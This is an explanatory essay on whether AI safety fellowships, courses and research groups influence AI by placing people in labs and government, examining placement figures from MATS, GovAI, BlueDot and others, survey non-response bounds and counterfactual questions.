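# Personnel flows as a route to impact for AI safety training programs and research groups

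## What does it mean for influence to travel through people?

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI governance, a neighboring field, deals with the laws, institutions and company policies under which people build and use AI. A small number of organizations make most of the decisions that matter to either field. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable models and decide what to train and when to release it. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models and advise on their risks. Legislatures and ministries write the rules.

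People outside these organizations can try to influence such decisions by publishing research, building tools or giving advice. They can also work there themselves or help others do so. Training programs (courses, fellowships and mentored research placements that prepare people for safety or governance work) exist largely to help people move into these organizations. Research groups have the same effect more incidentally, when staff leave for a lab or a ministry. The claim that these moves make AI safer depends on a chain of separate events, and people often treat evidence for one event as evidence for all of them.

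### People compared with papers, tools and advice

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) gives an early account of this pathway. Dafoe reasoned that someone, such as a researcher, chief executive, general or head of state, eventually makes a decision that matters, and that earlier research helps only if it has left assets this person can draw on. These assets include technical solutions, competent advisers and the credibility that gets advisers heard. In his "product model", the value of research lies mainly in its written answers to specific questions, while his "field building model" also counts the value of training junior researchers, giving them credentials and placing them in jobs. He estimated, as a personal judgment, that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product.

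Dafoe's reason was that a plan written years ahead will almost certainly not fit the situation that arises. He illustrated this with the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see the danger of an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on technical details, alliance politics and the peculiarities of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that the useful preparation is to have experts available who can adapt and whom the decision-makers trust.

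Every lab can read a paper at once, whereas an employee works for one employer at a time. Papers also leave a record of dates and citations, and software tools leave a record of users. An outside adviser leaves less of a record, perhaps a written submission or a line in the acknowledgments, and has no power to make decisions. An employee may have some of that power and can answer unforeseen questions for years, but mostly does so under the employer's name and on the employer's instructions.

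Some evidence suggests that movement between organizations matters more where less research is published. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found little co-authorship between academic and corporate researchers in generative AI, but noted that hiring decisions show experts constantly moving between the two groups. It also found some evidence that publicly available AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. If labs keep publishing less, more of what they know will stay with their staff, and a larger share of the knowledge they exchange with outsiders will move through hiring.

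One organization often uses every channel at once. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a year in which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in London, published papers, gave labs feedback on their safety frameworks (company policies that set limits on acceptable risk) and helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Alumni of its programs took jobs at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AISI. If the UK AISI now adopts an idea that GovAI once published, the idea could have arrived through the paper, a meeting or a former fellow, and it would look the same in each case.

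*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives a further argument for working through people. Bergal wrote it as a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds many of these programs. She argues that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how readily people can be persuaded. It also depends on the friend adding to the work that gets done, which won't happen if the friend takes a job that somebody just as good was about to accept.

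### The five links

Influence travels through people when a program recruits and trains someone, that person takes a job and changes something there, and the change affects how somebody builds or governs AI.

Recruitment is easy to observe because a program holds the application, the score and the decision. It can also be very competitive. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for fewer than a hundred places on its three-month fellowships. Admission shows that the selectors rated someone highly, but not that the person will learn much or shares the program's aims. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a map of the field's programs by a participant in one of them, lists as a possible "leak" that many people who enter research programs care little about extreme risks from AI.

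The evidence that training worked is a measured gain in skill or a piece of work that the person could not have produced before. MATS, a research mentoring program, aims to develop depth in a specialist field, breadth of knowledge across AI safety, and "taste", meaning good judgment about which questions to pursue and when to drop them. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, it asked participants to rate their own improvement and asked mentors what each participant could achieve within a year. A mentor's opinion that someone could get a job is evidence about the training, but getting the job also depends on vacancies, rival candidates and what the person wants. The map of the pipeline describes people who "keep 'fellowship hopping'", most of whom are also applying for jobs that are hard to get.

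Programs report the jobs people take much more often than anything later in the chain, partly because an evaluator can often find a person's employer, team, title and start date on a public profile. But a new employee may spend two years on tasks someone else chose, or leave before finishing any.

Evidence of change has to show that the organization did something differently, such as running a new test, adding a clause to a policy or postponing a release. It also has to include a record that connects the change to the person, such as authorship or a colleague's account. A memo that nobody acts on is part of the person's work, so it belongs with the evidence about their post.

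Establishing the last link, the effect on AI, requires observing a result such as a deployed model refusing a dangerous request it would otherwise have answered, or a regulator enforcing a rule. Institutions can change without producing such a result. A safety institute may improve its tests but have no power to delay a release, and a ministry may draft a bill that the legislature drops.

Anthropic gives a rare public example from this end of the chain, with both the change and its use in a deployed system on record. A participant in its fellowship developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. The method blocks whole classes of attack after a handful of examples, and Anthropic describes it as a key component of the safeguards it deployed under ASL3, a tier of stricter precautions. But the method came out of the fellowship itself,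 so the influence came through a research product and did not depend on the participant taking a later job. The account also comes from the company that ran the program, and it does not show what Anthropic would have deployed otherwise.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people at each step reach the next. Of 160 recruits, 80 learn something useful, 40 take a relevant post, 20 change something there and 10 affect how AI is built or governed. An evaluator who counts the people in relevant posts will report four times as many successes as one who counts only those who affect how AI is built or governed. Counting placements can also understate a program's impact. MATS believes that most of its expected impact comes from a few exceptional people. If so, a program with few placements could achieve more than one with many.

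### Where people start and where they go

Programs differ in how many of these links they try to supply. A short course mostly recruits people and teaches them the basics. BlueDot's free *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks. Participants read, write and discuss in online groups of about eight. The course page lists employers of BlueDot alumni, from Anthropic to NATO, but gives no estimate of how many alumni would work there without the course.

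A mentored fellowship lasts longer and pairs each participant with an experienced researcher. The next MATS cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Participants receive a stipend, a computing budget and mentors from labs and nonprofits, and can apply to continue for another six to twelve months.

In a lab-run fellowship, the likely future employer does the training. Anthropic's fellows work for four months on projects that staff propose, and the next cohort starts in January 2027. Such a program is also a long job interview, so it is hard to tell whether the lab trained a new researcher or evaluated one it would have hired anyway. Terms vary by program. OpenAI's fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers mentors and computing support but no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

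Policy fellowships prepare people to influence government, from inside or outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces a cohort, chosen from 3,700 applicants, that will develop detailed policy proposals on subjects such as how government should evaluate frontier models. A fellow can do this without holding a government post, in which case they influence government through advice.

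Research groups employ researchers, some of whom later leave. The categories overlap: GovAI is a research group, but it also runs fellowships and lends staff to outside bodies such as the UK's technology ministry and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. These loans place people inside an institution without a permanent move.

When people join a frontier lab, the most important distinction is whether they take safety roles, which aim to reduce harm, or capability roles, which aim to make models more capable. The name of an employer or program isn't enough to tell which kind of role a person holds. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists tracks in AI safety and AI security, but also in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems performance, where the skills are useful for either purpose.

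Outside the labs, some people go to government safety institutes, where they may test models before release, or to legislatures and ministries, where they may draft laws or brief those who vote on them. Others join nonprofits, where they usually have to influence labs and governments through papers and advice, the same channels that moving people into these institutions was meant to supplement.

A few people start new organizations, creating jobs rather than filling them. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, after taking part in MATS in 2023. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. In Bergal's account of Hobbhahn's career, someone also gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university, and a grant later paid for his early safety research. MATS, the book and the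 grant may each have been necessary, and if so, it would be equally fair to credit any one of them with all of Apollo.

### Placement, causation and impact

A placement is a fact about where someone works at a given time. Saying that a program caused the placement means comparing it with what would have happened without the program. Claiming impact means also saying that the institution acted differently because this person held the post, and that AI was built or governed differently as a result.

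In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters asks two counterfactual questions about any placement a program reports: whether the person would have got the position anyway, and whether the employer could have hired somebody equally good. On this view, a placement makes the field larger only if both answers are no; otherwise the program has moved a person around.

A person who does well after a program might have done so anyway. When a good outcome reflects whom the program admitted rather than what it did for them, it is called a selection effect. A fellowship that admitted only people who already had job offers could teach them nothing and still report perfect placement. No real program selects this way, but all of them look for ability and motivation, and able, motivated people tend to find work in the field.

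People who join one program would often have joined another if it hadn't existed. When asked what they would have done without MATS in the winter of 2023–24, one participant named an ordinary software job, and another named a competing fellowship or, failing that, a doctorate.

A program can also influence when people enter AI safety, even if they would have entered anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is acceleration, getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that those with a better option would presumably take it. One of the people Bergal quotes would probably have found their way into AI governance regardless, but said a grant and a GovAI fellowship made them useful much sooner. Acceleration is a real benefit if the time gained matters, but demonstrating it requires evidence of when the person would otherwise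 have entered the field, which career profiles don't include.

The other question is who would have held the job if the alumnus had not taken it. If the runner-up was just as good, the employer gained nothing from hiring the alumnus, although the runner-up is now free to do something else, which may be better or worse for safety. If the post would have stayed empty, the gain is much larger. Alumni can seldom tell which was the case, so, as Thomas-Walters points out, an evaluator has to ask employers.

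### One invented fellow

Ines writes software for a payments company. She takes a free online course on AI risk, then gets into a twelve-week mentored fellowship, scoring two points above the admission threshold. With her mentor she writes a paper showing that a common safety test allows models too few attempts at each task. A government safety institute hires her, and within a year it has rewritten its tests to allow more attempts. The new tests reveal a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, and the lab that built it adds a safeguard before releasing it.

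| Link | What an evaluator could see | What an evaluator could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Her application and score, and the scores of applicants who narrowly missed | Whether she was about to change careers anyway |
| Training | The paper, and her mentor's rating | How much she already knew, and whether she would have written the paper alone a year later |
| Post | Employer, title and start date | When she would have reached the institute without the fellowship, and who came second for the job |
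| Change | The revised test, if the institute publishes it, perhaps with her name among several | Who first proposed the revision, and who persuaded the director |
| Effect | A line in the lab's release notes about a safeguard added "after external testing" | Which test prompted it, and whether the lab's own staff had already found the problem |

Everything in the middle column is consistent with two different histories. In one, Ines would have stayed in payments without the fellowship, the institute had no other suitable candidate, and nobody there had noticed the fault in the tests. In the other, she had drafted an application to the institute before the fellowship began, and the runner-up for the job was an experienced tester who would have made the same revision a month sooner. To tell them apart, the evaluator would need to follow the applicants who narrowly missed the fellowship, ask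 the hiring panel about the runner-up, and find a colleague who remembers how the test came to be revised.

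## Where do alumni go, and how is it known?

A person's employer is the easiest thing to check after a program ends, but there is still little public data on where alumni work. Programs rely on emails to former participants and staff members' memories, while outsiders search LinkedIn. Most published figures put the share of alumni who stay in the field between 60% and 90%, but they are based on different measures taken at different times, and few are reported with a sample size.

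### Surveys, career profiles and staff knowledge

An alumni survey can collect facts that people don't post in public, such as which team they work on, who pays for their research and what other jobs they applied for. Its main weakness is that some alumni never answer. Someone who has left the field has little reason to tell a safety program about their new career, so the survey probably overstates the share who stayed. But people in demanding new safety jobs may ignore the survey too, which would push the estimate down.

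Respondents also classify themselves, and some cases are borderline. One respondent to a MATS alumni survey was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other topics and thought about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in their spare time. Another was doing a project at AI Safety Camp, itself a training program. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether either works in AI safety.

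Evaluators can use public career profiles to look up a whole cohort, including people who would ignore a survey, and the dates show how long each person stayed in a job. But some people have no profile, and others leave theirs out of date for years. A job title also may not show whether someone works on safety or capabilities. One respondent told MATS they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" on a team that builds deliberately flawed models to study how they go wrong, but someone in a capability role could hold the same title.

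Staff at a small program often know where people went before any profile shows it. But they hear more from alumni who stay in the field than from those who leave, and their lists go out of date. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of them with their employers. This list can't be used to calculate a placement rate, because ERA chose those 27 for working on risks from frontier AI. The page also places Claire Dennis at Microsoft in a profile and at GovAI in the list further down, and another entry uses CAISI's old name, which changed in 2025. ERA wrote that it did not intend an earlier set of alumni profiles as proof of impact, and that it might publish a separate evaluation.

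Whatever the method, who counts toward a rate depends on its wording. A count of people who "have gone on to work" in AI safety can include someone who left the field after three months, while a count of those who work in it now excludes that person. A program can compare its cohorts if it checks each one exactly one year after it ends, but not from a single snapshot of all alumni, because some finished four years ago and others last month.

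### The MATS survey and the people who did not answer

The best-documented placement figures come from a survey that MATS published in October 2024. In the first half of that year, MATS contacted alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong), 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% said they were working or interning on AI capabilities.

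About 35 MATS alumni were in alignment jobs or internships, 21 were independent researchers, one was in capability work, and the other 15 were doing something else. MATS combines the first two groups, 56 people in total, to report that 78% were working on alignment. The 35 matter more than the 56 for understanding how influence spreads through people, because an independent researcher has not joined an institution.

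In the same survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since leaving MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most about 25 of the 72 respondents, since some may not have given details.

MATS originally listed five alumni in capability work, but later corrected this to three because two had not completed the program in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three described their work at Anthropic as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one of them called it "alignment and pretraining". The third worked with safety-related startups at an incubator, which many people would not call capability work.

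Only one of the three is counted in the 1.4%. The other two first answered in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics, and MATS added them to the text for transparency. At least one of these late respondents must have been on Anthropic's pretraining team. Two cases are weak evidence about non-respondents in general, especially since MATS does not report how many other people replied late. But they do show that a deadline can exclude most of a small group from the statistics. The three known cases are about 2% of everyone MATS contacted, and there may be more among those who never replied.

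If the survey's 72 replies were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. Of those who replied, 56 were working on alignment. The true rate among all alumni was therefore between 36% (56 out of 157), if none of the 85 were working on alignment, and 90% (141 out of 157), if all of them were. In general, for N alumni, n replies and k positive answers, the true rate lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N. The table shows these bounds for MATS, along with the rates under two intermediate assumptions about non-respondents.

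| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | Working on alignment, including independently | Employed or interning in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | 36% | 22% |
| Half the rate of those who replied | 57% | 35% |
| The same rate as those who replied | 78% | 49% |
| All of them | 90% | 76% |

These limits differ from a pollster's margin of error, which measures how far a random sample may be off by chance. MATS contacted everyone, and the respondents selected themselves, so the range cannot be narrowed without an assumption about those who did not respond.

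Both extremes are implausible. Most alumni were working on alignment if at least 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27%) were. That is about a third of the rate among respondents, so the claim that most alumni stayed is fairly safe. The claim that nearly four in five stayed holds only if non-respondents closely resembled respondents. Whether most alumni had alignment jobs is open, since that would require 44 of the 85 non-respondents to have had one, a slightly higher share than among respondents.

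A program can narrow the range by contacting a small random sample of non-respondents, by phone or through mutual contacts, and applying their answers to the rest. It can also look up every non-respondent on LinkedIn. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, says in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that it has published its response rate and tried to extrapolate to non-respondents. Thomas-Walters found a published response rate for only two of the 17 programs in that audit.

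### What MATS has reported since

Outcomes were less favorable in a smaller follow-up. After the ten-week MATS program of winter 2023–24, 36 participants stayed on from April to July 2024 to finish their research. About five months after this extension ended, MATS interviewed or surveyed 18 of them. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job.

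Most of the 18 had not joined an organization that builds or regulates AI. Six were independent researchers, four were pursuing doctorates, and one had co-founded a new safety organization, Decode Research. MATS gives two figures for those who had joined existing organizations. The summary of its report lists 6% (one person) at technical safety organizations, while the body lists about 17% (which would be three people) at "established orgs". The second category is wider, which may account for the difference, but MATS does not explain it.

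Most participants in the extension hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and at least one person who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. One person did join a frontier lab, in a technical role outside safety. Participants' answers to a survey at the end of the extension suggest some reasons. At least 60% of the 16 respondents worried about whether they were technically ready, for example because top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas or location.

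Data on eighteen people from one cohort can't establish how often MATS alumni reach frontier labs. The extension also probably misses the quickest successes, because someone who got a lab job straight after the main program had little reason to apply for four more months of research. Five months is also a short follow-up for people changing careers. Still, this is one of the few cases where a program has compared what participants wanted with what they got. A placement rate doesn't show whether participants got the kind of job they wanted. The 78% includes as a success any participant who wanted a lab job but became an independent researcher.

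When recruiting for its summer 2026 program, MATS gave a higher figure, announcing that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". The same paragraph gave a total of 446 fellows, so a reader could easily infer that about 357 people do this work. In a notice for the same application round, though, MATS limited the claim to alumni who graduated before 2025. This restriction is sensible because it gives everyone at least a year to find work, but it makes the group smaller by an unstated number. By mid-2026, MATS had passed 500 fellows and was repeating the 80% figure for the same pre-2025 group.

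MATS doesn't explain in any of these notices how it arrived at the number. It may come from a survey, profiles or staff knowledge, and it may or may not include independent researchers. The rate could really have risen since 2024, because the group is larger, more time has passed and security work now counts. In 2024, the first four cohorts could have reached 80% only if about 70 of the 85 non-respondents had been working on alignment, a higher rate than among respondents.

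MATS may soon settle some of these questions. Replying to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but it does not appear to have published the analysis by early December 2026. Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving has investigated the program's impact in detail several times and has never made those investigations public. Funders may therefore know much more than outsiders about where alumni went.

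### Clay's dataset of 647 profiles

Christopher Clay instead searched for people on LinkedIn. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Clay chose programs that might lead directly to a job. Most center on research, but Talos, which covers European AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, put more weight on placing people.

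Clay's most reliable results are about movement between programs, because a profile either lists a second fellowship or doesn't. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both.

The programs differ in whether people tend to arrive from another fellowship or leave for one. At MATS, 15.1% of alumni had done another fellowship beforehand and 6.9% did one afterward. At ERA, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one after, and Clay suggests that ERA acts as a feeder for other programs. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, and another thirteen between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research program. Clay points out that people are less likely to list a junior fellowship on their profile than a prestigious one, so the true overlap is probably greater.

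Clay found it surprising and not very efficient that more than 10% did another fellowship after one that should have led to a job. A commenter replied that a fellowship pays for a career change, which takes some people six months and others three. Repeat fellowships also make placements harder to count, because two programs can include the same person's job in their results. Each program's placement rate may be correct, but adding their placements together would count that person twice. Claire Dennis, for example, went from ERA to a year at GovAI and then to Microsoft. GovAI's 2025 report lists Microsoft as a destination of its scholars, so both programs may well have recorded her move.

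Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted. When a commenter asked for his definition, Clay said he had worked quickly and had no formal one. He calls the result directional.

The similarity between Clay's rate and the figure from MATS only weakly supports either estimate, because they partly describe the same people. MATS participants make up 218 of the 647 profiles in Clay's dataset, about a third. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship when he looked them up. If he counted them as working in AI safety, his rate would be too high.

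Missing alumni are a larger problem here than in the MATS survey. The dataset covers only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay guesses that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. If the share is half, the same calculation as before gives a retention rate between 40% and 90%. If it is a third, the rate is between 27% and 93%. Someone who has returned to ordinary software work may well leave a twelve-week AI safety fellowship off their profile, and would then be missing from the dataset.

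Coverage also seems to differ between programs. The 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows MATS later reported, ERA's 84 cover at most 42% of its 200, and Talos's 62 cover about three quarters of the 83 alumni it reports. These comparisons are rough because the dates don't match exactly, but they suggest that the pooled average gives Talos too much weight for its size.

Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs and in which roles. Clay replied that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This figure counts everyone at a lab whose profile doesn't mention a safety team, which could include policy staff, security engineers and alignment researchers with generic titles. It is therefore not the share of alumni in capability roles, and is hard to compare with the 1.4% who told MATS that they worked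 on capabilities. It also omits safety staff, so it is not the total share at frontier labs. One also can't tell from a job title whether such work does harm.

The nonprofit finding may matter more than the 80% figure. If most alumni who stay in the field work for nonprofits, most of them don't work at a lab, a ministry or a safety institute. They may do valuable research, but a high retention rate is not evidence that a program has moved people into the organizations that build and regulate AI.

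### Figures from other programs

GovAI, Anthropic, Talos and LASR Labs also publish placement rates. The first three are mentioned above. LASR Labs is a 13-week program in London in which participants write a technical paper in small teams.

| Program | Rate | What it counts | Out of how many | Where the program gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 60% | A longer-term role in AI governance one year after the fellowship | Not given | Annual report |
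| Talos Network | 70% | Moved into a role contributing directly to AI policy or safety, 2022–2025 | 58 of 83 | Donation appeal |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Recruitment post |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | Not given | Call for applications |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the programs because the programs define success differently, and some of LASR's successes would not count under GovAI's definition. GovAI has one of the lowest rates but also one of the strictest definitions. It checks at a fixed time and excludes temporary jobs, graduate study and AI safety work outside governance. LASR has the highest rate and a looser definition. It says alumni "have gone on to" the field, with no limit on when or for how long, and mentions safety research within a doctorate among the things they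 do.

GovAI's report also gives two figures for the number of participants in its three-month fellowship in 2025, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on talent. Neither can be the denominator for the 60%, because people who finished in 2025 had left less than a year before the report appeared. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which should let it publish the number of people in each group. For now it names destinations, such as Anthropic and several think tanks, without saying how many alumni went to each.

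Talos is the only one of the four that gives both the numerator and the denominator. Its alumni now work at the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules for general-purpose models, and at the UK AISI, the OECD, national parliaments and think tanks such as RAND Europe. Talos funds six-month placements for fellows at such institutions, at €20,000 each, and does not say whether the 58 include people who were in those placements at the time. It also mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 may leave out the most recent graduates, which would be reasonable if the 58 leaves them out too.

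The Anthropic fellowship's hiring rate applies to unspecified "past cohorts", so the number of hires is unclear. The rate would mean about five hires if it covered little more than the first cohort, which Anthropic planned for only 10 to 15 people, and at least 70 if it covered all of the more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025.

In other respects this is the most reliable placement figure of the group, because Anthropic is also the employer and knows, without surveying anyone or interpreting profiles, whether a former fellow works there and on which team. In the MATS extension, by contrast, nobody clearly achieved a planned move to a lab. The difference is not surprising, since the Anthropic fellowship also serves as a job interview. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

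Short courses produce lower rates, as expected of programs that require less of their participants. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. Because the course is free and short, even a much smaller share could be a large number of people.

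### People who leave research groups

Fellows always leave after a few months, but staff at a research group may stay for many years, and a group that keeps its best people hasn't failed to place them. To measure where a group's staff go, an evaluator has to start with everyone who worked there on a particular date, follow them for a fixed period and count those who stayed as a separate category. If the evaluator looked only at people who left, a group that kept thirty researchers and lost two to a frontier lab would seem like a direct route into industry.

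GovAI again has the most detailed recent record. In 2025 it supported 15 Research Scholars, who hold one-year posts. GovAI reports that scholars moved on to the UK AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft, and that three former scholars received more permanent research posts at GovAI. It does not say how many went to each outside employer. Its full-time staff grew from around 30 to 40 over the year, but this is a net figure, so the numbers of arrivals and departures are unknown.

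The first job after a research group can be less important than the second. Jade Leung worked at GovAI and then at OpenAI before she joined the UK AISI. By November 2025 she was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. A list of alumni's first destinations would put her under frontier labs and omit her more senior government post, while a list of current employers would put her under government and omit her time at OpenAI.

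The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, closed in April 2024 after almost two decades at the University of Oxford, so it has no staff to keep a list of its alumni up to date. GovAI began as a program inside the institute. When it became a separate organization, its researchers changed employer but kept working on the same things, and someone searching career profiles could mistake this for a wave of departures. Allan Dafoe, who led the program, made a more usual kind of move when he joined Google DeepMind.

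Many researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, are doctoral students, who have to leave when they finish. Rohin Shah went on to do safety research at Google DeepMind, Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined the faculty at MIT, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. An evaluator who counted only jobs at labs and in government would count only Shah as a success, even though a professor or a founder may train many of the people who later take such jobs.

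OpenAI, a frontier lab, set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike joined Anthropic to continue his work on alignment, and Sutskever co-founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence. When safety researchers move from one lab to another, the number of safety researchers in the field doesn't increase, although the move may still matter if one of the labs makes better use of them.

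These people are all well known, so they are easy to trace and probably had more offers than most of their colleagues. Their careers are therefore a poor guide to what happened to junior staff. An evaluator could find out more without the groups' help by using archived staff pages, which list everyone at a group on a chosen date, including people who never mention it on LinkedIn. Public profiles would then show where most of the people listed were working one, two and five years later.

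## Would alumni have entered AI safety anyway?

A complete record of where alumni work would still not show how much of their success is a selection effect, because many applicants want to work in the field before any program admits them. ML4Good, for example, offers its free eight-day bootcamps to people "who want to work on reducing catastrophic and existential AI risk", so graduates who later do such work already wanted to do it before they attended.

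MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort (26%) had applied before. This suggests that one rejection often doesn't stop people from trying again, although the figure leaves out everyone who gave up.

A study from outside AI illustrates how many applicants can succeed without a program's help. Athey and Palikot (2022) evaluated a program in which experienced technology workers mentored women in Poland who wanted technology jobs. More women applied than the program could take, so the researchers admitted applicants at random. They estimate that mentoring raised the chance of finding a technology job within four months from 29% to 42%. The 42% alone would overstate the program's effect, because 29 in every hundred women would have found a job anyway.

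If a share *a* of participants enter a field and a share *b* would have entered it without the program, the program's effect is *a* − *b*. In Poland, the effect was 13 percentage points, a little under a third of the placement rate the program could have advertised. The placement rates that GovAI, LASR Labs and others publish are all values of *a*. The Polish value of *b* may not hold for AI safety, where jobs are scarcer and newcomers may find it harder to get in without help.

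### What programs publish about the counterfactual

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked for evidence about *b* at 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, Talos, LASR Labs and the Anthropic fellowship. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, none had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for their alumni survey, two put caveats about their methods beside the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on what participants said.

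Thomas-Walters used AI tools to search the programs' public pages and checked every figure against its source page. Because the audit covers only public pages, it leaves out private work such as Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS. But applicants and smaller donors can't see that work either, and at least $70 million has gone into such programs.

The programs with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same. If Kidd is right, funders are partly responsible for the shortage of evidence, since they could have made publication a condition of their grants.

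ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It said in a comment that the assessment includes a full cost per outcome, and that it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, which stops an evaluator from picking whichever measure looks best afterward. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. Until then, the published cost per outcome will be lower than the cost per outcome the program caused. If half of the outcomes would have happened anyway, the true cost is twice the published figure.

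In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the most significant number in any of the programs' reports. Thomas-Walters argued that people keen enough to do months of unpaid research are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own. If so, MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from how it selects participants.

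The 30% can also support the opposite reading. Someone might offer to work without pay because they expect the mentoring to change their career, and these alumni answered after seeing what MATS did for them. Their answers may also reflect their savings. Thomas-Walters is surely right that the respondents were motivated, but motivation alone doesn't show that they had another way into AI safety.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

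BlueDot Impact has tried to separate the people it redirected into AI safety from those who were already heading into the field. It received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. From application forms, CVs and career plans, staff judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, they surveyed alumni and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and found that 123 of the 342 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

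The number rose by 105, but BlueDot has no matching figure for similar people who did not take the course. Some of those people would have entered the field over the same two years. Interest in AI and its risks grew quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. BlueDot says its graduates now have far more opportunities in AI safety.

BlueDot checked the 105 people's application forms to find out how many owed their new career to the course. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, either because they planned a different one or because they had no plan. BlueDot compared their applications with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot believes the course helped them find useful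 roles sooner and do better in them.

At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20 who changed direction. BlueDot concludes that all 20 would otherwise be elsewhere, though in the body of its analysis it says only "most". If the true number were 11, a bare majority, the cost would be nearly £13,700 each. Even that might be cheap for an entire career in AI safety, but in that case a donor who had only the £1,400 figure would overestimate the course's cost-effectiveness at changing careers almost tenfold.

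The estimate of 20 could be too high, because anyone who applies for a course on AI alignment is at least curious about it, and some of those with no career plan might have come across the field again during 2022 or 2023. It could also be too low, because many people never act on tentative plans, and the course may have turned some of the 85 applicants' vague intentions into careers.

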